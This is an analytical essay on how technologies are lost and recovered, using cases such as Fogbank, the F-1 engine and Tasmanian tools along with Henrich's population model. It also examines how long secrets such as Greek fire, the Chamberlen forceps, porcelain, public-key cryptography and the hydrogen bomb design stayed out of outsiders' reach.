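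In 2000 the NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". It stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other warheads and resumed it only in 2004. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for thirty years, and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, so this one opened about a year late.

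When the final batches proved faulty in March 2007, the NNSA began an emergency effort called Code Blue. It missed the September 2007 deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008.

The dates in GAO's report suggest that relearning the process took about as long as planned. The planners allowed two and a half years between the opening of the plant, in March 2005, and the first refurbished warhead, in September 2007. Both happened a year late, so the gap was still about two and a half years. The emergency effort may have prevented a longer delay, but late construction caused most of the delay that did occur. The agency needed the two and a half years because it had lost the knowledge of how to run the process.

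The often-quoted cost of $69 million needs similar care.

| What the NNSA paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the problems with Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the Pantex assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |
| Total overrun | $69 million |

Less than a third of the money went directly on getting the process to work. But the total covers only the overrun, not the planned cost of the new plant, which the NNSA would not have needed if it had kept the old one. The overrun was between 2 and 3 per cent of the whole W76 programme's estimated cost of $2.7 billion in the 2006 financial year.

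Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants nuclear disarmament, says the loss of Fogbank had been used to argue for designing new warheads. The group counters that the laboratories only had to give the problem some emphasis. GAO's findings partly support this, because steadier funding for the pilot plant would probably have helped. But Code Blue gave Fogbank the highest priority and still missed its deadline, so the technical problem was real.

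The NNSA avoided a similar recovery for the B61 bomb. It needed a plastic that it no longer manufactured, and it spent $11 million on an alternative that could not hold the required shape. The military then dropped a 1960s requirement that had ruled out the old plastic, so the agency took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling. It completed the programme without regaining the ability to make the plastic, but only because it had old bombs to take apart.

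### The F-1 engine

The Saturn V rocket lifted off on five F-1 engines, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The engines last flew in 1973, when a Saturn V launched the Skylab space station. NASA kept the plans, despite a popular story that it threw them away, so the F-1 is a better test than Fogbank of how much complete drawings help in recovering a technology.

For most of the next forty years, hardly anybody wanted an F-1. Then, around 2012, NASA was considering new boosters for its next large rocket, and two companies proposed a modernised version of the engine. A small team of engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, most of them too young to have seen a Saturn V fly, set out to learn how the original worked.

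The drawings left out the adjustments that welders and machinists had made by hand. Some workers kept notes, but these were not part of the official plans. A drawing might specify a weld but not explain how to make it on a large, awkward part without warping the metal. By 2013, many of the suppliers had gone out of business, and few welders had practised the methods needed to follow the drawings.

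The form of the records also caused trouble. Modern engineers use three-dimensional computer models to calculate how heat and stress will affect a part, but the F-1's designers had left drawings on paper and film. The Marshall team took a stored engine apart, scanned the pieces with patterned light, and built its models from the scans, so the models matched the parts as workers had made them.

The engine also had features its designers had found by trial and error. In early tests the burning fuel sometimes began to pulse violently, and the pressure waves could destroy the engine in less than a second. Nobody could calculate how to prevent this, so from 1962 the engineers set off small bombs inside the combustion chamber to start the pulsing, then changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel and tried again. After about 2,000 full-scale tests they had a plate, divided by metal baffles, that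 made the pulses die away in about a tenth of a second. The drawings give the position of every hole in that plate, but they don't show whether the engine would still be safe if someone moved the holes to suit a modern manufacturing method.

In January 2013 the team successfully fired one restored part, the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the engine's fuel pumps. The companies' new design, the F-1B, would have replaced many hand-welded parts with simpler ones made by modern methods. But NASA stayed with solid-fuel boosters, and nobody built a complete F-1B.

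The engineers therefore came to understand the F-1 well and got one component working again. Nobody knows whether a newly built engine would run smoothly or what it would cost. The practical loss is small, because rocket builders can get as much thrust from other engines or from a larger number of small ones.

### What was missing from the records

The table compares the five cases. The years out of use are approximate.

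| Technology | Years out of use | What was missing | How people recovered it | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman concrete | About 1,300 for large buildings in western Europe; related mortars survived | Large projects, trained crews and, in most places, ash | Smeaton's experiments and later cements; researchers inferred hot mixing from old samples | Fairly short experiments for an equivalent; nearly a decade of research on the Roman method |
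| Damascus steel | 140 to 240 | The right ore, and the knowledge that its impurities mattered | A blacksmith's trials combined with chemical analysis | About ten years' work by a small team |
| Scurvy cure | More than 40 in the navy | The reason lemon juice worked | A chance result with guinea pigs, then tests of many foods | Small at first; about 25 more years to isolate and manufacture the vitamin |
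| Fogbank | At least 8 while the NNSA wanted it | Staff, plant, most records, and the knowledge that an impurity mattered | A new plant and research into the failed batches | $22 million on production problems, within a $69 million overrun, plus the plant |
| F-1 engine | About 40, mostly without demand | Workers' adjustments, old manufacturing skills, suppliers | Engineers dismantled and scanned an old engine and fired one part | Unknown, because nobody has built a complete engine |

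Damascus steel, the scurvy cure and Fogbank are the most similar cases, because in each one people had a process that worked but did not know which part of it was essential. They could write down everything they knew and still leave out the vanadium, the vitamin C or the impurity. The instructions worked until somebody changed the ore, the fruit or the cleaning method. After that, even people who followed them correctly got bad results.

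Losing an ingredient that nobody knew mattered is different from losing tacit knowledge. No smith in Damascus knew about vanadium, so an unbroken line of apprentices would not have preserved the steel's pattern once the ore changed. Interviews with Fogbank's retired makers might have helped the NNSA in other ways, but the makers could not have warned it about an impurity they did not know they needed.

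The F-1 only partly fits the pattern. Its designers did not fully understand why their fuel plate worked, but much of what the Marshall team lacked was ordinary workshop skill that nobody had recorded. Roman concrete fits less well. The Romans did not understand the chemistry, and Vitruvius may have left out hot mixing. But large-scale concrete building seems to have ended because the big projects stopped, and Smeaton later succeeded without the missing details.

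Not understanding a process can also make it harder to recover. The first smiths and the navy's first suppliers needed only to happen on the right materials. Those who came later had to find out why those materials worked, which could be harder than the original invention. For Damascus steel, this took instruments that could detect a few thousandths of one per cent of vanadium. But the people who recovered these technologies understood them better than the inventors had. A steelmaker can now add vanadium to any suitable iron, and a ship can carry vitamin C as tablets, so a change of ore or fruit alone would no longer cause the same loss.

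For most of the years in the table, few people were looking, or they were looking in the wrong place. Damascus steel was missing for well over a century, but Verhoeven and Pendray needed only about ten years to reproduce it. The navy's delay had another cause. For much of the time, its doctors were still issuing juice every day and did not realise that they had lost anything.

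## How many practitioners a skill needs to survive

Étienne Fortier-Dubois argues that only small, isolated groups tend to lose useful techniques. If so, such losses could be mostly in the past, because few societies are isolated today. But even in a huge civilisation, only a handful of people may have a particular skill, so its survival also depends on how many practitioners it needs.

### What Tasmania lost

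Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the islanders then lost valuable skills because too few people were left to learn from one another. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

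The clearest loss is of bone tools. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. Wear marks suggest people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly.

Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the islanders were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But one archaeologist has suggested that the older fish bones came from the guts of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, which this suggestion does not explain.

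Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians were making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. This is a serious objection to Henrich's theory, which predicts that the hardest skills will go first. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that bone tools have to be considered together with the skills that depended on them. If the tools were used for sewing, Tasmanians lost that skill too, but the evidence for this use is indirect.

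The Tasmanians might also have dropped some tools because the tools were not worth the trouble in that climate. Henrich doubts this because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, lived on similar foods and used bone-tipped arrows, fishing nets and sewn capes.

The Torres Islands, in the Pacific, are a better example of people losing something they wanted. Their first inhabitants must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. In the early twentieth century the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the islanders using bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. They had obvious uses for canoes and the raw materials to build them. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of canoe-building, but some had partly regained it by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is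 not detailed enough to establish why the skill disappeared.

### Henrich's model

Suppose *N* people learn a skill, such as making nets, and each has a score for how well they do it. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best practitioner. Most fall short, and α (alpha) is the size of the most common shortfall. Luck, mistakes and experiments also make learners' results vary, and β (beta) measures how widely. A few learners therefore end up better than the person they copied.

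Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually high scores. The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its most common value. The best of *N* people is expected to be β ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. So:

best practitioner = old average + β ln *N*

new average = best practitioner − α + 0.577β

Putting the first line into the second gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

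change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill declines if copying loses more than the best practitioner's lead can make up. Setting the change to zero gives the threshold *N*\*, the number of learners needed to keep the skill steady:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had between 800 and 1,000 learners for a typical skill. He starts from a population of 4,000, halves it because men and women did different work, and leaves out children. The lower figure also leaves out older people. The table shows what would happen to three skills with 800 learners.

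| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed (*N*\*) | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 83 | Improves by 2.3β |
| 7 | About 620 | Improves by 0.3β |
| 9 | About 4,550 | Declines by 1.7β |

A fall in population can therefore ruin a difficult skill while easier ones keep improving, which would fit the slight improvement in Tasmanian stone tools. Henrich expects people who get worse at a difficult technique to switch to a simpler one. An inventive islander might rediscover the lost technique, but it would soon disappear again because too few people would learn it well.

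### What the assumptions do

*N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may differ greatly from the population of a village or country. A thousand learners in regular contact could maintain the skill in the middle row. If they split into two isolated groups of 500, both would fall below the threshold. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, which uses a different model, also finds that one connected population keeps far more tools than two separate halves.

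The assumption that everybody copies the best practitioner is unrealistic, as Henrich acknowledges. Vaesen and colleagues cite many studies of small societies in which people say they learned mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that people often start with a parent and later learn from someone more skilled. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters.

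Henrich also worked out what happens if only a fraction *p* of learners copy the best and the rest copy their parents. The change in skill is then *p* times as large, but the threshold stays the same. This assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they did, the skill would need more learners to survive.

The threshold depends heavily on the long tail of the Gumbel distribution. With 800 learners, the best result is about 5.2 standard deviations above the average under a Gumbel distribution, compared with about 3.2 under a normal distribution (the bell curve). If learners' results followed a normal distribution with the same average loss and standard deviation as the skill in the middle row, the threshold would rise from about 620 people to roughly two million.

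Henrich and colleagues think the choice of curve is unimportant because larger populations do better with either. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that population can matter, but it means neither 620 nor 4,550 should be taken as a real minimum for any craft. Dwight Read, an anthropologist who has criticised the model since 2006, and Claes Andersson argue in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) that the model works only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill.

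The model also treats α as fixed. Vaesen and colleagues object that people who notice their nets getting worse can practise more, which would reduce the shortfall. A smaller population might also accept slightly worse nets, since it needs fewer fish.

### Evidence from toolkits

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the effect of population size by comparing ten Pacific island groups, where the sea makes it easier to tell who was in contact with whom. They counted the fishing tools in use around the time Europeans arrived and scored each by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16, according to Ridley's newspaper column on the study. Their paper, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), reports that islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. But the sample is small, and one of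 the ten groups, Hawaii, had 275,000 people. Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) disputes the finding and also covers Tasmania and the Arctic.

Mark Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors, and his colleagues found a similar link in 40 small societies that produced their own food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), they report that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of running out of food did not explain the link.

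Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no link between population size and tool complexity. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Only Kline and Boyd's study and one by Collard's group on food producers supported the population theory. Four of the other six found that tools were more complex only where the environment was riskier. People who could starve if a hunt failed may have had more reason to make elaborate and reliable equipment.

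Henrich and colleagues reply that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data, and that one did not test the theory. They also object that the studies used the recorded population of each group, although many groups traded and intermarried with their neighbours. Some records also look unreliable. One source gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts of California, while another gives 3,900. These are good reasons not to treat the negative results as a refutation, but poor data cannot support the theory either.

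Even a firm link between population size and tool complexity would not prove that Henrich's mechanism caused it. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally mends a plough. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation can therefore make a society's tools more complex while reducing the number of people who know each skill. The two supportive studies did not control for specialisation.

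### Experiments with groups

In 2013, Maxime Derex and his colleagues reported an experiment in which 366 students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net earned more but was harder to make. After each round, players could see the other group members' scores and copy their methods.

The larger groups were more likely to keep making nets. Andersson and Read reanalysed the data and concluded in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) that larger groups did worse. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players in groups were no better or worse, the chance that nobody in a group of *N* would make a net is 0.8 to the power *N*.

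| Group size | Groups in which nobody was making nets at the end | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The results are close to what chance would produce. A group of sixteen usually kept the net because it had sixteen chances to include somebody who could make one. Individual players did slightly better in larger groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Derex replies that the theory mainly relies on this advantage of larger groups. That is fair, but Henrich's model also depends on learners using the best practitioner's skill to raise the average, and the table's figures don't test that.

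Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether learners benefit from having more people to copy. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles in ten chains. Chains in which each person could learn from three predecessors did better than chains in which they could learn from only one. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite with paper planes, which flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane but not when they saw two or four. The extra examples may have been too much to remember.

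### What the number means today

Millions of people may read about a field while only a few dozen can carry out a particular step in it. If readers cannot learn the step without those practitioners, *N* is a few dozen. Under Henrich's formula, the hardest skill that *N* learners can maintain has an α/β of 0.577 + ln *N*.

| Learners (*N*) | Highest α/β they can maintain |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
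| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 |

One insider counted about fifty good nuclear weapons designers in the United States in the late 1980s. Increasing the number of learners from fifty to a million only about triples the difficulty they can cope with. Better teaching can help much more. If a skill has an α/β of 7, teaching that halves α cuts the number of learners needed from about 620 to about 19. So a modern specialty could survive with far fewer people than a Tasmanian craft needed, if it is taught well enough.

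Writing reduces α when it gives learners something they would otherwise have to guess. In an experiment described in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), players who could see exactly which resources others had combined to make an item reproduced it easily, while others had to work out the missing combinations. Records and objects can also let people learn from practitioners who are dead. A sophisticated weaving technique disappeared from Tonga after Europeans arrived, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

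But instructions help less with difficult skills. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson taught people to tie knots. Some saw only the finished knot, some also saw the stages of tying it, and some could work with an experienced partner. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the partner made a difference only for the most complex knots. A written manual may therefore help least with the skills already most at risk of being lost.

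Schooling can reduce α by teaching learners the basics before they meet an expert, so the expert can spend time on the hard parts. Measuring instruments help learners see their mistakes and make it easier to tell who is best. But instruments do not help with every skill. The warhead workers, for example, judged metal by eye.

Standard training may also reduce β, because people who use the same manual tend to make the same mistakes. If α and β both fall by half, the threshold does not change. Many Royal Navy doctors shared a mistaken idea about acidity and scurvy, so few of them were likely to discover the right answer by trying something different.

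The model describes a skill that gets worse over generations while the number of learners stays the same, so it leaves out sudden losses. A specialty with twelve practitioners could disappear as abruptly as the skill of making Fogbank did, even with excellent teaching.

To find out whether a specialty has too few practitioners to survive, researchers would need to count the people who can do the critical step without help, not everyone with the relevant job title or degree. They would also need to know how many people are learning it and whether laboratories in different companies or countries share what they know, since secrecy could divide a hundred practitioners into five groups of twenty.

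Researchers would then have to measure α and β by giving teachers and their students the same task and having judges score the results without knowing who did the work. Henrich and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Bell estimated both for women learning to weave in Tonga. The weavers' scores fitted a Gumbel distribution better than a bell curve, and Bell's estimates suggested that the skill could decline if the instructors were not good enough. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025) reports that people passing knots along a chain of learners copied a figure-eight knot more accurately than a sheet bend, so researchers would probably have to measure each critical step separately.

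The most direct evidence would come from testing successive groups of trainees on the same task, with the same equipment, over several decades. If a specialty had too few practitioners to maintain its skills, average scores would fall even if the number of trainees held steady. Measuring only the final output could miss this decline, because better machines might make up for weaker skills until somebody had to work without them.

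## How long secrets have lasted

People who keep a technique secret deliberately limit how many others know it. This leaves fewer people who could leak the technique, but also fewer who can pass it on.

Most secrets are not reversals, because outsiders never had the technique. A secret becomes a reversal when its keepers lose the technique too, as the NNSA did for a time with Fogbank. But every long-lived secret shows how long a working technique can stay out of reach of people who want it. That period may be much shorter than the time the first holder keeps the technique secret, because outsiders sometimes find it years before the holder admits to having it.

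### Greek fire

In the 670s the Byzantine navy began spraying enemy ships with a burning liquid. Historians often date the weapon to about 672, and Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost* dates the battle in which it destroyed an Arab fleet to around 678. The chronicler Theophanes, writing more than a century later, credited an architect named Kallinikos who had fled from Syria. According to Gizmodo, it is more likely that many people developed the weapon over decades, and Kallinikos may not have existed.

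Byzantine crews pumped Greek fire, a burning liquid, through a bronze tube called a siphon on the bow of the ship. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on the sea. The Byzantines' enemies had good reason to want it, but none of them copied it for about five hundred years.

In a 1992 article, later reprinted as *Secrecy, technology, and war* (2017), the historian Alex Roland explained how the Byzantines protected the secret of Greek fire. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he describes the weapon as a system of ship, tube, cauldron and liquid. Shipwrights built the ships in several ports. Smiths in other parts of the shipyards made and fitted the cauldrons, and bronze workers probably made the siphons. Chemists brewed the liquid in the main arsenal at Constantinople. The sailors who operated the weapon may never have met any of these people. A spy or deserter could give away only part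 of the secret, because the people who knew the parts were "never in the same place at the same time".

The division protected the secret even when enemies captured the equipment. Around 814 the Bulgars took 36 siphons and a large supply of the liquid, but they seem never to have used them. They had nobody trained to heat the liquid, build up the pressure and light the jet without burning their own ship. A late thirteenth-century Latin collection, the *Book of Fires for the Burning of Enemies*, included a formula for Greek fire, but its readers still could not reproduce the weapon.

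It is harder to say when the Byzantines themselves lost Greek fire. An article from Southern Cross University mentions recorded uses in 1099 and 1108, and says the recipe survived until the empire fell in 1453. Gizmodo says the knowledge was gone by 1204, when crusaders captured Constantinople, and perhaps long before. A loss by 1204 seems more likely, because the Byzantines would surely have used the weapon against the crusaders' fleet if they still had it. But they may have stopped using it because they lacked oil or working ships, while they still knew how to make it.

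The oil in Greek fire probably came from around the Crimea, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire*. If the Byzantine Empire lost access to those wells, its chemists could have known the whole recipe and still been unable to make it. Nobody has found a document that shows whether the empire lost the recipe or the oil.

### What Haldon's reconstruction recovered

John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, has done the most to work out how the weapon functioned. In *'Greek fire' revisited* (2006), he reports wide agreement that the liquid was based on petroleum and was unrelated to explosive mixtures. Popular accounts often add quicklime, sulphur or saltpetre to the recipe, and the World History Encyclopedia lists all three.

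Haldon also built a replica of the Byzantine flamethrower, which used crude oil and threw flames 10 to 15 metres, according to the World History Encyclopedia. The test shows that a crew could have produced the effects described in the chronicles with petroleum, heat and a pump, without any mysterious ingredient. It does not show that the Byzantines used the same pump or mixture. Haldon had an advantage over the Bulgars, because he already knew how modern flamethrowers work.

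The exact recipe for Greek fire matters little now, since napalm does the same job and there are better weapons than either for setting fire to ships. Chinese armies had a flamethrower with a double-acting pump and a petroleum fuel by the early tenth century, while the Byzantines were still guarding theirs. Byzantine secrecy therefore kept the weapon from the empire's neighbours, but did not prevent a similar one from being used elsewhere.

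### Why dividing a secret makes it fragile

Dividing the Greek fire system kept it from the Bulgars, because an enemy had to obtain every part to use it. The same division meant that the Byzantines would be unable to use the weapon themselves if they lost any one part.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that five groups each know a different essential part of the secret. In any century, each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of dying out and a 30 per cent chance of leaking its part to the enemy. The enemy's chance of getting the whole secret in a century is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. The owner's chance of keeping all five parts is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of losing the weapon.

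The owner could reduce the risk of losing the secret by having a second, independent group learn each part, but then two groups could leak each part.

| Groups that know each part | Owner loses the technique within a century | Enemy obtains every part within a century |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two | 5% | 3.5% |

Doubling the number of groups cuts the risk of loss to about an eighth but makes a complete leak fourteen times as likely. A ruler who worries more about spies than about losing the secret would choose the first row.

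The real risk of loss was probably lower than this estimate. At 41 per cent per century, Greek fire would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of lasting five hundred years. Shipwrights and bronze workers also had other customers, so their skills would have survived without the weapon. The skills of making the liquid and training the operators were more likely to be lost, since nobody had another use for them.

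According to traditional accounts, only the imperial family and an otherwise unknown family called Lampros knew the complete secret. Rivals regularly deposed or murdered Byzantine emperors, often before they could prepare an heir. If the tradition is true, each violent succession risked losing the only people who knew how the parts fitted together.

### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of French Protestant refugees in London, had a secret that far fewer people knew. Early in the seventeenth century, or slightly before, one of them invented obstetric forceps, curved blades that fit around a baby's head so that the birth attendant can pull the baby out. Other practitioners faced with an obstructed birth mostly had hooks, which killed the child. The family kept the forceps to itself for over a century and grew rich on its reputation.

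The forceps were easy to hide because nobody could tell from a living baby how it had been delivered. According to stories, the family brought them in a large covered box, sent the relatives out of the room and worked beneath a sheet. The stories may be exaggerated, but the family must have needed some such precautions, because a midwife who saw the blades clearly could have described them to any competent smith.

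The family was open about having a secret. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered to sell the method in Paris to François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician. Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen tried for hours to deliver the baby but failed, and the woman died. He then translated Mauriceau's textbook into English and announced in the preface that his family could deliver babies in such cases without hooks. He apologised for not explaining how, saying that his father and brothers made their living from the method.

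The secret came out gradually. Hugh Chamberlen seems to have sold some version of it in the Netherlands near the end of the century, and the buyers also kept it secret. Around 1720 Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed an instrument of his own design in Paris. The last Chamberlen to practise with the forceps died in 1728, and within a few years English practitioners were publishing descriptions. In 1813 the family's original instruments turned up under the floor of a house in Essex where one of them had lived.

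Outsiders therefore had a strong motive and knew that the instrument was possible, and any good metalworker could have made it. The secret still lasted for more than a hundred years. Two generations of obstetricians made no progress even though they knew a solution existed, which is the knowledge Wiener valued so highly. Perhaps many of them thought the Chamberlens were boasting, which would have been reasonable after the failure in Paris.

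### Porcelain

Unlike the rival obstetricians, European potters could handle the product they were trying to copy. Chinese porcelain, which was white, hard and translucent, had reached Europe by the fourteenth century. Wealthy Europeans paid very high prices for it, but nobody in Europe could make it.

A finished porcelain bowl gives very little evidence of how the potter made it. True porcelain needs kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at very high temperatures, and a mineral that melts and fills the gaps between the clay particles with glass. The kiln must reach at least about 1,300 degrees Celsius, and firing changes the raw materials so much that an early chemist could not identify them in the finished piece. Italian potters working for the Medici in the 1570s guessed from porcelain's translucence that it contained glass, so they mixed ground glass into their clay and got an attractive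 but softer material.

Europeans worked out the secret of porcelain in Saxony. Its ruler, Augustus the Strong, was holding captive a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, who had claimed he could make gold. Böttger worked with Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a scientist who had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses. They tested different clays systematically and produced hard porcelain in 1708. Augustus opened a factory at Meissen in 1710.

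They succeeded without inside information from China. François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit, sent home a detailed description of the work at Jingdezhen, the main centre of production, but he wrote it in 1712, after they had succeeded. He had learned much of it from Christian converts among the workers, which suggests that the Chinese industry was not very well guarded. Thousands of people there knew parts of the process. Korean potters had also made porcelain for centuries, and some helped to start production in Japan in the early 1600s. The technique stayed out of Europe for nearly four hundred years mainly because of distance, and also because the ingredients were hard to guess.

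Augustus guarded his own secret far more carefully but kept it for a much shorter time. He confined Böttger and housed the factory in a fortress, but workers from Meissen took the method to Vienna, where a factory was making porcelain by 1719, about eleven years after the discovery. A rival ruler in the next country could bribe a Meissen worker more easily than any European could reach Jingdezhen.

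### Public-key cryptography

Twentieth-century governments employed mathematicians and engineers to make discoveries that would be secret from the start. One discovery at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, stayed secret for 27 years, but Britain had exclusive use of it for only about six.

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody usually had to deliver. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began to wonder whether this was necessary. He had read a wartime American report on a way to protect telephone calls by having the listener add noise to the line and later subtract it. Only the listener knows what the noise was, so the speaker needs no key. Ellis realised that the receiver of a written message might also help to encrypt it, and by early 1970 he had shown that this was possible in principle.

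He could not find a practical method, and for three years neither could his colleagues. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one based on prime numbers. The receiver multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding the message requires knowing the two primes. Multiplying 10,007 by 10,009 to get 100,160,063 is easy, but recovering the two primes from the product takes longer, and with numbers hundreds of digits long it becomes impractical. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

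Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a version of Cocks's method in 1977. None of them knew of the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ was better placed than most to keep its secret because few people knew it, all of them were bound by law, and outsiders had no hint that the problem could be solved. Outsiders still rediscovered the solution because they had their own reason to look for one. Computers were getting cheaper and businesses were starting to link them together, so more people needed to exchange coded messages with strangers. The mathematics was old and anyone could learn it.

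### The hydrogen bomb

The design of the hydrogen bomb was a different kind of secret, because everyone knew that the United States had the bomb. In 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the main idea, which was how to use a fission bomb to set off a separate charge of fusion fuel.

Officials had been nervous about discussion of the hydrogen bomb even before there was a workable design. In the spring of 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article on the bomb for *Scientific American*. In *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Bernstein says that nobody was more scrupulous about secret data than Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission still had several thousand copies and the printing plates destroyed, because it thought that having someone like Bethe write on the topic at all gave something away.

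The United States kept its 1951 design for a two-stage hydrogen bomb from the Soviet Union, its most important rival, for less than five years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this type in 1955, followed by Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Historians still argue over how much each country owed to espionage, to hints from allies and to its own physicists.

The US government kept the idea behind the hydrogen bomb from the public for 28 years. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an account of it by Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training who had worked it out from published material and interviews. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never seen a classified document. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September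 a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The article appeared in November.

The government's lawsuit helped confirm that Morland was broadly right, since it would have had little reason to suppress a wrong guess. His success also shows that an idea can be recoverable from public sources long before anyone puts it together. But no private group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb since. Bernstein concludes from Wellerstein's history that the information needed for nuclear weapons has long circulated and that the fissile material is much harder to get.

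### Inventions under secrecy orders

Besides the few famous cases, the United States government keeps many inventions secret. Patent examiners pass sensitive applications to the military and other agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent and Trademark Office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Each order lasts one year, and the government can renew it (Federal Register, 2025).

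The Patent and Trademark Office reported 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024, according to *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' table of the official figures. It imposed 356 new orders in that financial year, nearly three times as many as the year before. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, gives a later total of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks* but gives no source for it.

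Agencies rarely release these secrets. In the five years to September 2024, the office lifted 81 orders and imposed 674, with about 6,000 in force at any time. But if an order stays in force until somebody asks for its removal, its long duration may show only that nobody asked. One official described a natural tendency under the wartime version of the system to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

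An invention under a secrecy order may also be known to others. Of the 356 new orders, 145 were of the mildest type, which mainly restricts export. The Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2016* (2016) notes that most orders cover inventions made with government support. The people most likely to use these inventions therefore often have them already. According to *invention secrecy 2018*, also from the Federation, the agencies have not released their criteria for choosing inventions, so outsiders cannot tell how many orders hide something important.

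### What long secrets have in common

The table gives the time for which outsiders who wanted each technique lacked it. The dates of the older cases are rough.

| Secret | Holder | How long outsiders went without | How it ended | Did outsiders know it was possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Byzantine state | About 500 years | The holders lost it | Yes |
| Obstetric forceps | One family | Over 100 years | Sale, leaks and independent invention | Yes, from the 1670s at the latest |
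| Porcelain | Potters in China, later also in Korea and Japan | Nearly 400 years in Europe | Rediscovery in Saxony | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ | About 6 years | Rediscovery, then disclosure 21 years later | No |
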